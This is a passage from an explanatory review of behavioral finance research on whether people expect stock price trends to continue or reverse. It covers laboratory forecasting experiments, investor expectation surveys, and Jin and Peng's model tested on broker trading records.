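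The explanation draws on research on working memory, the small amount of information that a person can actively use at one time. The past values stayed on the screen, so participants did not have to remember them. But Afrouzi and colleagues argue that people can attend to only a few of the items in front of them, and that the newest item is more likely to be one of them.

They tested this by drawing attention away from the latest value. One group saw a red line at zero, the true average. Another had to click on the value from ten periods earlier before making each forecast. Both changes removed at least 60% of the overreaction in forecasts of the next value. In forecasts two periods ahead, the red line worked about as well, but clicking had a weaker and less certain effect.

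A later test fits the explanation less well. When Afrouzi and colleagues told participants that the long-run average was zero, overreaction fell by only about a fifth to a third, according to the *Internet Appendix*, and the smaller estimates were not statistically distinguishable from no effect. A forecaster whose only mistake was a poor estimate of the average should have stopped overreacting. Perhaps a line on the screen keeps the average in view, while people soon neglect a figure in the instructions. In that case, the problem includes how people use the average as well as whether they know it.

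Other theories explain these results less well. Diagnostic expectations, a formal model based on representativeness, assumes that people exaggerate the change that new information should make to a correct forecast. When values are independent, the correct forecast never changes, so the model predicts no overreaction, but participants overreacted most in this case.

Overreaction was stronger at longer horizons, which a simple misjudgment of persistence does not explain either. If participants had mistaken independent values for a series with a persistence of 0.45, the latest value should have had almost no effect on their forecasts ten periods ahead, because 0.45¹⁰ is about 0.0003. Stronger overreaction at longer horizons may help explain why De Bondt's participants, who forecast 7 and 13 periods ahead, followed past trends.

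Results from Afrouzi and colleagues also challenge both theories of streaks. To test whether beliefs about changing regimes explained the forecasts, they told some students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the series was autoregressive, with a fixed average and persistence. These students' forecasts implied a persistence of 0.65 when the true value was 0.2. The figure was 0.56 among students who knew only that the process was stable and random, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance. In Rabin and Vayanos's model of the law of small numbers, a higher latest value should lower the next forecast, but in these data it raised the forecast strongly. The broader claim that people expect continuation when they are unsure about the process behind a series is easier to defend, because participants had to work out the average and persistence for themselves.

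### Patterns in real stock charts

The Singapore students who repeated Bloomfield and Hales's experiment also forecast real stock prices. Bao and colleagues showed each student 20 charts without names or dates. Each chart covered a year of daily prices for a randomly chosen S&P 500 company, starting between 2008 and mid-2018, and every series began at 100. Students forecast the price 30 days after the chart ended. One randomly chosen chart determined their pay, which was 10 Singapore dollars minus half a dollar for each percentage point of error.

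Bao and colleagues counted a reversal whenever an indicator called moving average convergence divergence switched between a buy signal and a sell signal. Traders calculate this indicator from the gap between a faster and a slower moving average of the price. Bao and colleagues used it because daily prices change direction so often that counting every change would reveal little about trends.

The students followed trends less on charts with more reversals, as they had with the artificial series, but this effect was not statistically significant. The autocorrelation of the price, which measures how closely successive prices resemble each other, better predicted trend-following. Students also responded to the price's volatility and range. Every step in the artificial graphs was the same size, so the number of reversals may have mattered there partly because the graphs had few other features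 to notice.

The patterns did not help the students, who predicted the direction of the price correctly about half the time. They did worse on charts with more reversals. This could happen even if the prices followed random walks, because Bao and colleagues' tests allowed for random walks with a steady drift. A stock that drifts upward strongly will show fewer reversals and be more likely to rise over the next 30 days.

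Students who overreacted to the artificial series were not significantly more likely to overreact to the stock charts. Bao and colleagues conclude that the behavior depends mainly on the task and the pattern rather than the person. Each student gave only sixteen answers on one task and twenty on the other, so the study measured individual habits roughly and could have missed a weak personal tendency. Still, the result is a reason not to label someone a trend-follower from one kind of graph.

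### Buying, selling and the length of a run

Johnson, Tellis and MacInnis (2005), in *Losers, Winners, and Biased Trades*, asked people to buy or sell stocks after runs of different lengths. Participants preferred to buy past winners and sell past losers, even when neither choice was better. The length of the run affected their choices, and buying and selling decisions were not symmetrical. According to Ball (2012), in *Not all streaks are the same*, each participant read a stock report that highlighted a recent run of gains or losses, made one decision and gave a reason for it. Many of the reasons alluded to the hot hand or the gambler's fallacy.

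These consumers chose the opposite of what Andreassen and Kraus's students did, although both groups made simulated trades. One likely reason is that a report highlighting a run presents past prices as a pattern, whereas the students saw prices one at a time. Andreassen and Kraus also found that attention to changes affects how people extrapolate, which is consistent with this explanation, but none of these studies compared the two formats directly.

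In *Blowing Bubbles*, a companion paper about runs of company earnings, Johnson and Tellis (2005) propose that people first expect a run to continue and become skeptical as it grows longer. In Rabin's model, people instead expect reversals after short runs and continuation after long ones. Johnson and Tellis also define runs differently from most studies of streaks, counting earnings of $2, $4 and $6 a share as a run of three, although they contain only two increases.

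An experiment in China produced results closer to Johnson and Tellis's skeptical stage. Shu Lin and three colleagues published the study in 2006, and Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's business journal, summarizes it. The 285 participants included accountants and MBA students at Fudan University. They imagined that they had won 100,000 yuan in a lottery and divided it between two stocks with almost identical fundamentals, one of which had been rising and the other falling for three, six, nine or twelve months. They also chose which stock to sell if they needed cash for a computer, and forecast how each stock would move. The longer a stock had been rising or falling, the more they expected it to reverse. They were also more inclined to sell a stock the longer it had risen.

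Lin and colleagues call this the gambler's fallacy, but if two companies have the same fundamentals and one stock has fallen for a year while the other has risen, a participant may reasonably think that the first is now cheaper. The sample may also overstate how common firm expectations are. The researchers kept only 135 questionnaires, after discarding those from people who knew nothing about the stock market or gave inconsistent answers, such as choosing to buy the rising stock but putting more money into the falling one. People without firm expectations are especially likely to answer inconsistently.

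The American and Chinese experiments differed in their wording, in how they described the runs and in the choices they offered, so culture may not explain their different results. The Singapore students also reacted to Bloomfield and Hales's graphs in the same direction as the American students had, though less strongly.

Averages can also hide opposite reactions. Ball had 60 undergraduates predict simulated coin tosses and bet 10 to 50 cents on each prediction. They believed the tosses were random, but a program arranged winning and losing streaks to occur when a student was ahead, behind or about even. This let Ball separate the effect of a streak from the effect of having more money to bet. Of the 59 students who varied their bets, 42 did so in a way that was related to streaks:

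| Pattern of betting | Students |
|---|---|
| Generally bet more after wins than after losses | 22 |
| Generally bet more after losses than after wins | 7 |
| Bet less after longer streaks of either kind | 6 |
| Other patterns | 7 |
| No significant pattern | 17 |

Many of these students changed their approach as a streak grew, so even in the first two groups, some students did not follow a simple rule. The students bet on their own predictions, not on the price of a stock. Those who bet more after wins may have felt confident in their luck, which may also be why many roulette players place more bets after a win. These larger bets are weak evidence that someone would expect a rising stock to keep rising.

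### What student and unpaid forecasts can show

Andreassen and Kraus did not pay their forecasters for accuracy, De Bondt's incentives were weak, and the 100,000 yuan in the Chinese study was imaginary. Low pay could make people careless, but it does not seem to explain the overreaction that Afrouzi and colleagues found. In a later experiment, they had 419 people make forecasts in 40 rounds at a lower rate of pay and 40 at a higher one, in random order. Higher pay neither raised the participants' scores nor reduced their overreaction.

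The MIT students overreacted about as much as the online participants, even though they were all studying electrical engineering and computer science and had taken a statistics course. These results make it more plausible that investors misread charts in the same way, at least when they have only a chart to go on.

Conclusions about trading are harder to draw. Unlike a student in a simulation, an investor who sells after every rise may pay fees and taxes, and knows what the stock originally cost. Investors can also look up a company's profits or leave the decision to a fund manager. Lin and colleagues' participants were less likely to sell after a long rise if they knew more about the stock market. If more knowledgeable people also manage more money, an average that counts every participant equally will misstate the pressure on prices.

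## Surveys: what investors say they expect after gains and losses

Most participants in laboratory experiments have no savings at stake in the series they forecast. Surveys include people who do, and some surveys about the stock market have run for decades. But researchers cannot control what respondents already know or how they understand the questions.

In the best-known study of this kind, *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns*, Greenwood and Shleifer (2014) compared six American surveys with past stock market returns, money flowing into stock funds and later returns. Investors expected the highest returns after the market had risen, but the returns that followed tended to be low.

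### Six surveys of the whole market

The surveys measured expectations differently. Gallup asked individual investors how optimistic they were about the market over the next 12 months, and Greenwood and Shleifer subtracted the percentage of pessimists from the percentage of optimists. The American Association of Individual Investors did much the same with its members, but asked about the next six months. Chief financial officers and the consumers in a University of Michigan survey gave expected returns as percentages. The economist Robert Shiller's survey recorded the share of wealthy investors who expected the market to rise. The oldest series comes from the editors of Investors Intelligence, who have classified the outlook of investment newsletters since 1963.

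| Survey | Years | Correlation with Gallup | Correlation with flows into stock funds | Correlation with dividend-price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 1996–2011 | – | 0.69 | −0.33 |
| Chief financial officers | 2000–2011 | 0.77 | 0.71 | −0.44 |
| Individual Investors association | 1987–2011 | 0.64 | 0.42 | −0.31 |
| Investors Intelligence | 1963–2011 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.19 |
| Shiller | 1999–2011 | 0.39 | 0.51 | −0.55 |
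| Michigan | 2000–2005 | 0.61 | 0.40 | −0.57 |

The average correlation between pairs of surveys was 0.43. Shiller's and Michigan's moved in opposite directions, but they overlap in only 17 months.

For several years Gallup also asked investors what percentage return they expected, and their answers had a correlation of 0.84 with the balance of optimists over pessimists. Greenwood and Shleifer used this relationship to convert the whole series into expected returns. By their estimate, the average investor expected a return of 14.3% in January 2000, near the top of the dot-com boom, and 3.9% in February 2009, near the bottom of the financial crisis.

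The market's return over the previous 12 months explains 61% of the variation in the Gallup series, between 13% and 19% in four of the other surveys, and almost nothing in Shiller's. Respondents also expected higher returns when prices were high relative to dividends. Greenwood and Shleifer calculate that a 20% rise in the market over a year raised Gallup investors' expected return by about 1.8 percentage points. Their coefficient for chief financial officers implies a rise of about 0.7 points.

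Earnings growth and unemployment explained little more of investors' expectations once Greenwood and Shleifer accounted for past returns and the price level. Investors therefore seem to extrapolate returns, not company profits. This is a problem for the model of Barberis and colleagues, in which the investor extrapolates earnings but always expects the same return. Greenwood and Shleifer think such models are hard, though not impossible, to reconcile with the surveys.

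### Estimating the weight on each past return

To measure how quickly past returns lose their influence, researchers fit an equation of this form:

expectation = a + b × (w₀R₀ + w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …).

R₀ is the latest quarter's return, R₁ is the return of the quarter before, and so on. The weights w add up to one, and each is λ times the weight on the quarter that followed. If λ is close to 0, the latest return gets almost all the weight, and if it is close to 1, old returns matter almost as much as new ones. b measures how strongly expectations respond overall.

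Suppose a 10% gain raises the average forecast by 2 percentage points if it came in the latest quarter, by 1 point if it came one quarter earlier, by 0.5 if two quarters earlier and by 0.25 if three quarters earlier. Each effect is half the one before, so λ is 0.5. If only these four quarters matter, the weights are 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15. Gains of 10% in all four quarters would raise the forecast by 3.75 points, so b is 0.375. Real forecasts reflect several quarters' returns at once, so a computer searches for the values of a, b and λ that make the equation best fit the survey answers.

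Across the six surveys and an index that combines three of them, Greenwood and Shleifer's estimates of λ average 0.56. At that value, a return from four quarters earlier counts for about a tenth as much as the latest one (0.56⁴ ≈ 0.10). The estimates range from a very imprecise 0.33 for Shiller's survey to 0.92 for Michigan's. For Gallup, λ is 0.77, so a return from four quarters earlier counts for about a third as much as the latest.

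This method measures extrapolation, which is not quite the same as a belief about streaks. In the example, a single gain of 7.5% after three flat quarters raises the forecast by 1.5 points, the same as four gains of 4% in a row. The equation also gives every past return a weight of the same sign, so it cannot detect an investor who expects short runs to reverse and long ones to continue. The law of small numbers predicts this pattern when people are unsure about the source.

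### Stated expectations and later returns

Financial economists can estimate expected returns from market data, without surveying investors. The simplest measure is the market's dividend-price ratio. When this ratio has been low, meaning that prices were high relative to dividends, returns in the following years have tended to be low. Standard theories explain this by assuming that investors sometimes demand less compensation for risk, bid prices up and knowingly accept lower returns. If so, investors should say in surveys that they expect low returns when the ratio is low.

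All six surveys are negatively correlated with the ratio, as the table shows, whereas the theories predict a positive correlation. Gallup's series also has a correlation of −0.57 with a forecast that combines the ratio with interest rates and bond yields, and −0.48 with a measure of how far consumer spending exceeds its usual level. A third measure, which compares consumption with wealth, gives mixed results. The theories predict a correlation of +1 when there is no measurement error, and random error would only pull it toward zero, not below.

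Some of this evidence repeats the finding about past returns, however. When prices rise, the dividend-price ratio falls almost automatically, so anyone who becomes optimistic after a rise will disagree with forecasts based on that ratio. Comparing expectations with later returns is a more independent test. If investors forecast correctly on average, returns should be one percentage point higher when investors expect them to be one point higher. In the Gallup data, they were instead about 2 points lower over the next 12 months. That estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but Greenwood and Shleifer could reject the one-for-one relationship that correct forecasts would produce, both for Gallup and for most of the other measures.

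The same extra point was associated with total returns 7.5 points lower over the next three years, and this time the result was clearly different from zero. But 1996 to 2011 contains only about five separate three-year periods, and two great booms and crashes dominate them. The newsletters provide better support because their record starts in 1963. In that series, an extra point of expected return was associated with returns 1.5 points lower over one year and 5.3 points lower over three, both statistically significant.

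If so many investors buy after a rise, others must sell to them. Greenwood and Shleifer suggest that some of the sellers are companies issuing new shares when investors are optimistic. The number of companies going public each month had a correlation of 0.60 with Gallup's series. But the chief financial officers of large companies shared much of the Gallup investors' optimism, so companies may sell shares at high prices even when their managers don't expect low returns.

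### Ranking ten stocks for the week ahead

In *Extrapolative beliefs in the cross-section*, Da, Huang and Jin (2020) studied what people expect of individual stocks rather than the whole market. They used data from Forcerank, an online platform where people ranked ten stocks, usually from one industry, by how well they would do over the next week. Each participant's top stock scored 10 and the bottom one scored 1. Participants could not see one another's rankings, and the platform shuffled the starting order for each person.

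The sample covers 1,396 contests and 1,045 users between February 2016 and December 2017. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) compared language models with people in 1,283 contests from the same platform. They confirmed that people gave the latest return the most weight.

Da and colleagues estimated how much weight participants' rankings gave to a stock's return in each of the previous 12 weeks. They measured each return relative to the average of the ten stocks in the contest. Participants ranked a stock about 1.7 places higher than an average one if it had beaten this average by 10 percentage points in the latest week. The same lead one week earlier raised the ranking by 0.5 places, and three weeks earlier by 0.3. The method allowed each weight to be positive or negative, and all 12 were positive. This is evidence against the idea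 that people expect recent moves to reverse and older trends to continue, at least in weekly rankings.

When they fitted declining weights instead, λ was 0.55, so a return from four weeks earlier counted for about 9% as much as the latest. But past returns explained only about 6% of the variation in how people ranked the stocks.

Participants treated gains and losses differently. When Da and colleagues estimated the weights separately, the overall response was about four times as strong for losses as for gains. Losses also stayed in people's forecasts far longer, with a λ of 0.82 against 0.05. The estimates imply these effects on a stock's average ranking:

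| When the return occurred | 10 points above the contest average | 10 points below |
|---|---|---|
| Latest week | +1.7 places | −1.6 places |
| One week earlier | +0.1 | −1.3 |
| Two weeks earlier | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Four weeks earlier | 0.0 | −0.7 |

A gain in the latest week moved a stock's ranking about as much as a loss of the same size. The asymmetry comes almost entirely from older returns, where losses still lowered the ranking but gains hardly raised it. One week at 5 points above average raised a stock by 0.9 places, as did four such weeks in a row. One week at 5 points below average lowered it by 0.8 places, and four in a row lowered it by 2.4.

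Da and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to salience, meaning how much an event stands out. Bad news attracts more coverage, and returns from weeks when a stock had unusually heavy coverage also faded more slowly from the forecasts. Yan, Ye and colleagues (2026) later modeled a different asymmetry in *Asymmetric Nonlinear Return Extrapolation and Optimal Portfolio Choice under Stochastic Volatility*. Their investor reacts more strongly to poor past performance than to equally good performance but forgets both at the same rate. The Forcerank estimates better fit an investor who reacts about equally to both but forgets poor performance more slowly.

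Participants' rankings predicted returns in the wrong direction. The fifth of stocks they ranked lowest beat the fifth they ranked highest by about 0.08% a day, or 0.4% over the week. Participants expected recent winners to stay ahead, but returns in the contests that Chen and colleagues studied tended to reverse. In Da and colleagues' sample, the simple form of this reversal was weak. The previous week's return alone did not significantly predict the next week's, although the previous month's return did. The part of the rankings that past returns cannot explain also predicted returns in the wrong direction, so extrapolation was not the participants' only mistake.

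Forcerank stopped paying cash prizes in June 2016 because of legal risks, and participants then competed only for points. Da and colleagues found strong extrapolation both before and after the change. Among the 35 most active users, only one clearly bet against past returns, and the others did not extrapolate less with practice.

### German investors who expect reversals

Laudenbach, Weber and colleagues (2023) reached a very different result in *Beliefs About the Stock Market and Investment Choices*. In September and October 2019, they surveyed customers of a large German online bank who had traded stocks or stock funds within the past year. Of the 14,000 people invited, 2,083 finished the survey, and the researchers analyzed 1,961 of those responses.

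For the central question, respondents considered all the times in the past 50 years when the DAX, Germany's main stock index, had lost more than 20% over 12 months, and estimated its average return over the following 12 months. They did the same for five other ranges of past returns, up to gains above 20%. People who believe that returns trend should give higher estimates after gains than after losses, and those who believe that returns reverse should give lower ones.

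On average, respondents thought that the index had returned 13.5% in the year after its worst losses and only 3.8% in the year after its largest gains. The true averages lay between 7.4% and 9.5% in all six cases, with no clear pattern. Laudenbach and colleagues then compared each person's average estimate after gains with their average estimate after losses:

| Estimated return after gains, compared with after losses | Share of respondents |
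|---|---|
| More than 4 points lower (expects reversal) | 52.5% |
| Within 4 points | 31.9% |
| More than 4 points higher (expects continuation) | 15.6% |

Most of these investors therefore believed that annual returns are negatively autocorrelated, so that good years tend to be followed by poor ones. This belief was more common among respondents with more wealth, more investment experience and better financial knowledge. When asked what came to mind, respondents recalled dramatic market events, many of which had ended in a reversal. Those who recalled such events were more likely to believe in reversals generally.

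### Horizon, wording and the people surveyed

People may expect reversals over short periods and trends over long ones, which would reconcile these findings. Jin and Peng (2024) build a market model on this idea in *The Law of Small Numbers in Financial Markets*. In the model, recent price rises lower investors' forecasts and older rises increase them, while price falls have the opposite effects. They cite the German survey as evidence of the gambler's fallacy outside the laboratory.

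But the survey results do not follow this pattern across horizons. Forcerank participants extrapolated most strongly from the latest week's return, where the model predicts they would expect a reversal. Gallup's respondents and the German investors both forecast a year ahead, but their forecasts moved in opposite directions with the past year's return.

Differences between people explain more. In 2022 Laudenbach and colleagues put the same kind of question to samples of the general population in Germany and the United States. On average, both groups thought high returns tended to follow high returns, while a second sample of customers from the German bank again expected reversals. Laudenbach and colleagues report that Nagel and Xu found a similar split in the United States, where households became more optimistic after good returns and the financial professionals in a long-running survey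 became less optimistic.

The evidence on professionals is mixed, however. On Forcerank, 72 users identified themselves as financial professionals, most of them at brokerages and investment banks. They extrapolated too, but less than other users. Da and colleagues' estimates imply that a 10-point lead in the latest week raised a stock by about 0.6 places in the professionals' rankings and 1.5 in those of other users who gave an occupation. Newsletter writers and chief financial officers also became more optimistic after the market rose. Expertise seems to weaken extrapolation, but it does not reliably make people contrarian.

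The remaining possible explanation is the wording of the questions. Gallup asked people how they felt about the coming year, whereas the German survey gave them the past return and asked what had usually happened next. A person can know that recoveries have often followed crashes and still feel gloomy during a crash. Laudenbach and colleagues suggest that investors sometimes set aside what they believe about history because they think "this time is different", as many may have done during the dot-com boom. But the boom cannot be the whole explanation, because the newsletters show the same extrapolation in data starting in 1963.

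In the German survey, beliefs about history appear to have only a modest effect on forecasts. Respondents also forecast the DAX for the next 12 months, and an estimate one percentage point higher for the relevant historical case went with a forecast only 0.13 points higher. The gap between 13.5% and 3.8% would therefore change the average forecast by about 1.3 points, which news or the general mood could easily outweigh.

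Small changes in a survey's format also affect what people say they expect. Glaser, Iliewa and Weber (2019, as reported by Chen and colleagues) found that people had higher expectations when asked to forecast returns rather than prices, but lower expectations when shown charts of returns rather than charts of prices.

The sample and the question probably both matter. To separate their effects, researchers would need to ask the same investors both questions repeatedly as the market rose and fell. For now, neither finding has displaced the other. Yan and colleagues start from survey evidence that investors extrapolate, and the *Review of Financial Studies* published both Greenwood and Shleifer's article and, in 2026, the German study.

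### Whether respondents mean what they say

Some economists distrust survey answers altogether. Greenwood and Shleifer quote Owen Lamont, who ranked such data "just one rung up in the quality ladder above anecdotes". But careless, independent errors would mostly cancel out in an average of hundreds of people, and they would not make the averages of separate surveys rise and fall together or follow past returns. Respondents may still have been reporting a shared mood rather than a considered forecast, especially where they only had to call themselves optimistic or pessimistic.

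John Cochrane raised a subtler objection, that people may report risk-adjusted beliefs. Suppose a stock index is equally likely to gain 30% or lose 10%, so its expected return is 10%, while a safe deposit pays 2%. An investor who dreads losses might treat the index as no better than the deposit, acting as if the chance of a gain were only 30%, because 0.3 × 30% − 0.7 × 10% = 2%. If the investor uses this adjusted chance to answer a survey, the answer will be 2% because of a fear of losses rather than a poor forecast.

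Greenwood and Shleifer reply that everyone who answered in this way would report the safe interest rate, as the investor in the example does. Actual answers in the Gallup survey ranged far more widely and followed past returns much more closely than interest rates. The questions were also directly about the performance or return of the stock market.

Between 1998 and 2000, Gallup also asked investors for the lowest return they would accept. Their answers averaged 1.7 percentage points below the return they expected, so they did distinguish between the two. But the two series had a correlation of 0.87, which could mean that many people did not distinguish them clearly. Even then, the answers would conflict with the standard theories, which imply that investors demand lower returns when prices are high, because these investors demanded higher ones.

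The last objection is that people may barely act on what they say. The table of surveys shows that money flowed into stock funds when stated expectations were high, but this is weak evidence that beliefs drive purchases. Fund flows also follow past returns, so expectations and flows could both respond to a rising market without one causing the other.

The German study included an experiment that avoids this problem. After respondents had given their estimates, Laudenbach and colleagues showed a random half of them the true historical averages, which showed that one year's return had barely predicted the next. The other half learned only that the overall average was 8.5%. About four weeks later, 987 of them completed a second survey. Most of the change in beliefs had persisted, and the researchers then showed the first group the figures again.

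The information brought forecasts closer together. In the group that saw the full figures, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of expected returns shrank from 15 points to 10.6. In the other group it stayed at 15.

A few months later, the Covid-19 crash took the DAX's 12-month return from about 17% to about −23%. Investors who believe in reversals should see such a fall as a good time to buy, and the historical figures should have made them less eager. The published version, *Beliefs About the Stock Market and Investment Choices* (2026), reports from the bank's records that people who had initially believed in reversals bought significantly less stock during the crash if they had seen the figures. People were randomly chosen to see them, so differences in wealth or temperament are unlikely to explain the result. However, the researchers could not have planned this test in advance,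 because nobody foresaw the crash, and they found no systematic effect on trading in the calmer months before it.

Beliefs can therefore change what investors do, but stated beliefs are a poor guide to how much. Giglio and colleagues matched survey answers from clients of the fund company Vanguard to their accounts. As Laudenbach and colleagues describe the study, portfolios moved with expectations, but only about a tenth as strongly as standard models imply. The German records showed a similarly weak link. A price model built on the assumption that investors act fully on their stated forecasts will exaggerate how much money moves when opinions change.

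## Trading records: what investors do after gains and losses

In surveys, many investors say they expect rising prices to keep rising, but trading records show many investors selling stocks that have just gone up. A closely related habit is the disposition effect, the tendency to sell holdings that show a gain sooner than holdings that show a loss. An investor who expected winners to keep winning would sell the losing holdings sooner.

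The conflict may be smaller than it looks, since surveys and trading records usually cover different people, and many surveys ask about the whole market. Jin and Peng argue that one mistaken belief can produce both habits, because investors react in opposite ways to recent and older returns.

### One belief, two reactions to a price rise

In Jin and Peng's model, half of the investors believe in the law of small numbers and apply it to price changes. As in Rabin and Vayanos's model, these believers attribute what they see to a hidden, slowly changing quality, here the stock's, and to luck that tends to reverse. Over a short time dt, they think the price changes by

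dP = (θ − σαL) dt + σ dω,

where θ is quality, σ is the size of a typical piece of luck and ω is the unpredictable part of luck. L is a weighted average of past luck in which recent luck counts most, and α is again the strength of the gambler's fallacy. Jin and Peng set α at 0.5 and let luck from six months ago count a quarter as much as the latest luck. In monthly terms, believers expect about a tenth of last month's luck to reverse this month, a rate within the range that Benjamin and colleagues estimated from beliefs about coin flips.

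Believers see only prices, from which they estimate θ and L by Bayes' theorem. Their forecast of the price change over the next year, at the current rate, is

estimated θ − σα × estimated L.

After an unexpected price rise, investors increase their estimates of both the stock's quality and the coming reversal, because the stock may be better than they thought and may also have been lucky. With Jin and Peng's baseline values, a rise of $1 adds 25 cents a year to estimated quality and $1.27 a year to the expected reversal, so the forecast falls by $1.02 a year. The expected reversal halves about every two months, while the change in estimated quality lasts for years.

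If the price then stays flat, believers, who expected a fall, take this as further evidence of quality, and their forecast recovers. The table, calculated from Jin and Peng's equations, shows how a past rise of $1 affects the current forecast when all other price changes are the same. The last column is for an investor who infers quality in the same way but knows that luck does not reverse.

| Time since the rise | Believer's forecast, per year | Forecast without the gambler's fallacy |
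|---|---|---|
| None | −$1.02 | +$0.24 |
| 1 month | −$0.71 | +$0.24 |
| 3 months | −$0.27 | +$0.22 |
| 6 months | +$0.08 | +$0.21 |
| 1 year | +$0.30 | +$0.18 |
| 2 years | +$0.25 | +$0.13 |

The gambler's fallacy makes investors bet against recent price changes and extrapolate more strongly from old ones. In a simulation by Jin and Peng, simulated investors with this bias sold in 70% of the months that followed a month of rising prices and in 28% of those that followed a month of falling prices. The pattern reversed for the price change from five years earlier to one year earlier: they sold 36% of the time after a gain and 71% of the time after a loss.

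### From trades to momentum and reversal

The other half of the investors in the model are rational arbitrageurs, who know how dividends evolve and how believers think. When believers sell after a recent rise, arbitrageurs must be the buyers, and they buy only if they expect a good return. The model assumes their expectations are correct, so prices must tend to keep rising for a while. After a long climb, believers want to buy, and arbitrageurs sell to them only if they expect low returns, so low returns tend to follow. In the simulation, price changes over periods of up to eight months tended to continue over the next period of the same length, while changes over most longer periods tended to reverse.

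How prices first react to news depends on who trades against the investors who misjudge streaks. In Jin and Peng's model, when dividends rise unexpectedly, arbitrageurs anticipate momentum and buy so much that the price overshoots at once. When Jin and Peng replaced the arbitrageurs with simpler traders, who buy when the price is below their estimate of fundamental value and sell when it is above, the price reacted too little at first and too much later. Momentum and long-run reversal appeared in both versions, so they are safer predictions than the immediate reaction.

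In another version of the model, believers misjudge dividends and base their price forecasts on those misjudgments. This version produces much the same pattern of trading, so trading records alone can't show whether investors misjudge a company's dividends or its stock price.

### Accounts at an American broker

Jin and Peng tested these predictions on the records of a large discount broker from 1991 to 1996, a much-studied dataset. They kept only the more active investors. The stocks these investors bought had typically beaten the market for most of the previous three years but lagged it by about 1% in the month before the purchase. The stocks they sold had typically jumped in the month before the sale.

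A second test compared stocks day by day. Jin and Peng measured purchases minus sales as a share of all trading in a stock, and related this balance to the stock's past returns. A return 10 percentage points higher in the latest quarter went with a balance 1.7 points lower. The effect turned positive for returns from three or more quarters earlier, as the model predicts, but never exceeded 0.3 points. When they used the plain difference between purchases and sales instead, the effect of older returns was never reliably positive. The evidence that customers bet against recent returns is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they chased older ones. At a large Chinese broker, the effect changed from negative to positive after only about three weeks.

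One prediction failed. In the model, believers sell stocks with poor long-term records, but the customers mostly sold stocks that had done well over several years. Jin and Peng point out that people who like to buy long-term winners will have mostly long-term winners to sell. They also suggest that investors may enjoy selling a stock that has made them money.

The model also implies that the disposition effect should fade the longer investors hold a stock, because an old gain makes believers optimistic. On an average day, customers sold 0.32% of their holdings with a gain and 0.23% of those with a loss. For stocks bought within the past month, the figures were 1.2% and 0.7%. The gap had nearly disappeared for stocks held for more than a year, although Jin and Peng put that point at two years in their introduction.

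Jin and Peng estimate that customers were 50% more likely to buy more of a stock they already owned if they had a loss on it rather than a gain. Jin and Peng call this doubling down. On an average day, customers added to almost 0.15% of their losing positions, but to less than 0.1% of their winning ones.

If the same belief drives both buying and selling, the investors who double down most should also have the strongest disposition effect. Jin and Peng sorted customers into five groups by how the stocks they bought had done in the month before each purchase. Winners made up about 60% of sales in the group that bought after the best returns and 75% in the group that bought after the worst.

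That comparison is weaker than it appears because most holdings show a gain in a rising market, so an investor who sold at random could also sell mainly winners. The groups may also have held different proportions of winners. For example, if stocks tend to bounce back after a sharp fall, people who buy them then will soon have more gains to sell, whatever they believe about luck.

A related test avoids part of this problem by looking at the chance that a customer sells a given holding. Ben-David and Hirshleifer had found that this chance follows a V shape, rising with the size of either a gain or a loss. Jin and Peng found the same shape for stocks that customers had held for less than a month, but the two arms of the V came from different customers. The table shows how much a gain or loss 10 percentage points larger added to the daily chance of a sale, in percentage points.

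| Group, by return in the month before purchases | Effect of a larger loss | Effect of a larger gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest) | +0.63 | +0.16 |
| 2 | +0.83 | +0.18 |
| 3 | +0.39 | +0.27 |
| 4 | +0.12 | +0.56 |
| 5 (lowest) | +0.11 | +0.66 |

Customers who bought rising stocks sold them when they fell, and customers who bought falling stocks sold them when they rose. The effects of losses in the last two groups are not distinguishable from zero.

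### A preliminary test with mutual funds

Jin and Peng also looked for an effect on prices, using the quarterly holdings of American stock funds from 1980 to 2019. They gave a fund a high score if its stocks had done well over five years but poorly in the latest quarter, which is the pattern expected in a believer's purchases. They then gave each stock the average score of the funds that held it. A momentum strategy, which buys past winners and sells past losers, at first earned more among the highest-scoring stocks than among stocks in general, and later earned less.

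This agrees with the model, but the score comes entirely from past returns. A fund may hold such stocks because its manager looks for good companies at temporarily low prices, without holding any false belief about luck. The stocks' past returns may also predict their later returns, whoever owns them. Jin and Peng call the test preliminary.

### Beliefs or feelings about gains and losses

Most explanations of the disposition effect rely on investors' preferences and feelings rather than their forecasts. In Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, people judge outcomes against a reference point, such as the price they paid, and take more risk when they are behind than when they are ahead. An investor with a loss may hold on in the hope of breaking even, while one with a gain prefers to secure it. Theories of realization utility assume that people enjoy the act of selling at a gain and dislike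 selling at a loss. Another explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when evidence conflicts with their view of themselves. An investor can avoid some of this discomfort by keeping a stock that was a mistake to buy.

Any of these explanations, or mistaken beliefs, can account for the overall tendency to sell winners. An investor's first purchase of a stock helps more in telling them apart, because the investor has no earlier gain or loss on it. Jin and Peng found that first purchases also tended to follow a recent fall, with a median return 0.4% below the market's in the month before, which feelings about a purchase price cannot explain.

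Limit orders might make customers seem to bet on reversals even if they have no opinion about the next return. A standing order to buy below the current price is filled only if the price falls, and one to sell above it is filled only if the price rises. One advantage of the sports betting market in *Individual reaction to past performance sequences* is that bettors have no old position to close at a gain or a loss, although earlier winnings may still affect how much they are willing to risk.

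Jin and Peng think the fading of the disposition effect is hard to explain with the rival theories, in which investors measure gains from the purchase price and the effect has no obvious reason to weaken after a year. They accept that realization utility might explain the fading if investors' reference point gradually moved toward recent prices, but nobody has yet worked out such a theory. A simpler possible explanation is that customers who sell winners quickly have few left after a year, so the remaining winners belong mostly to customers who sell slowly. Comparing new and old positions within the same accounts would help rule this out.

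Doubling down separates the theories less clearly than Jin and Peng suggest. They are right that existing models of the disposition effect deal with selling and do not directly predict doubling down. But an investor who wants to get back to even may buy more of a losing stock because a smaller recovery will then be enough, and one who cannot admit a mistake may do the same. If doubling down and selling winners are linked, the same feeling could therefore be behind both as easily as the same belief.

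Even the customers who usually bought rising stocks showed some disposition effect, by Jin and Peng's measure. Jin and Peng conclude that realization utility, emotions or cognitive dissonance probably contribute to the effect along with the law of small numbers. That seems the most reasonable reading of these trading records.

### The same traders in stocks, gold and cryptocurrencies

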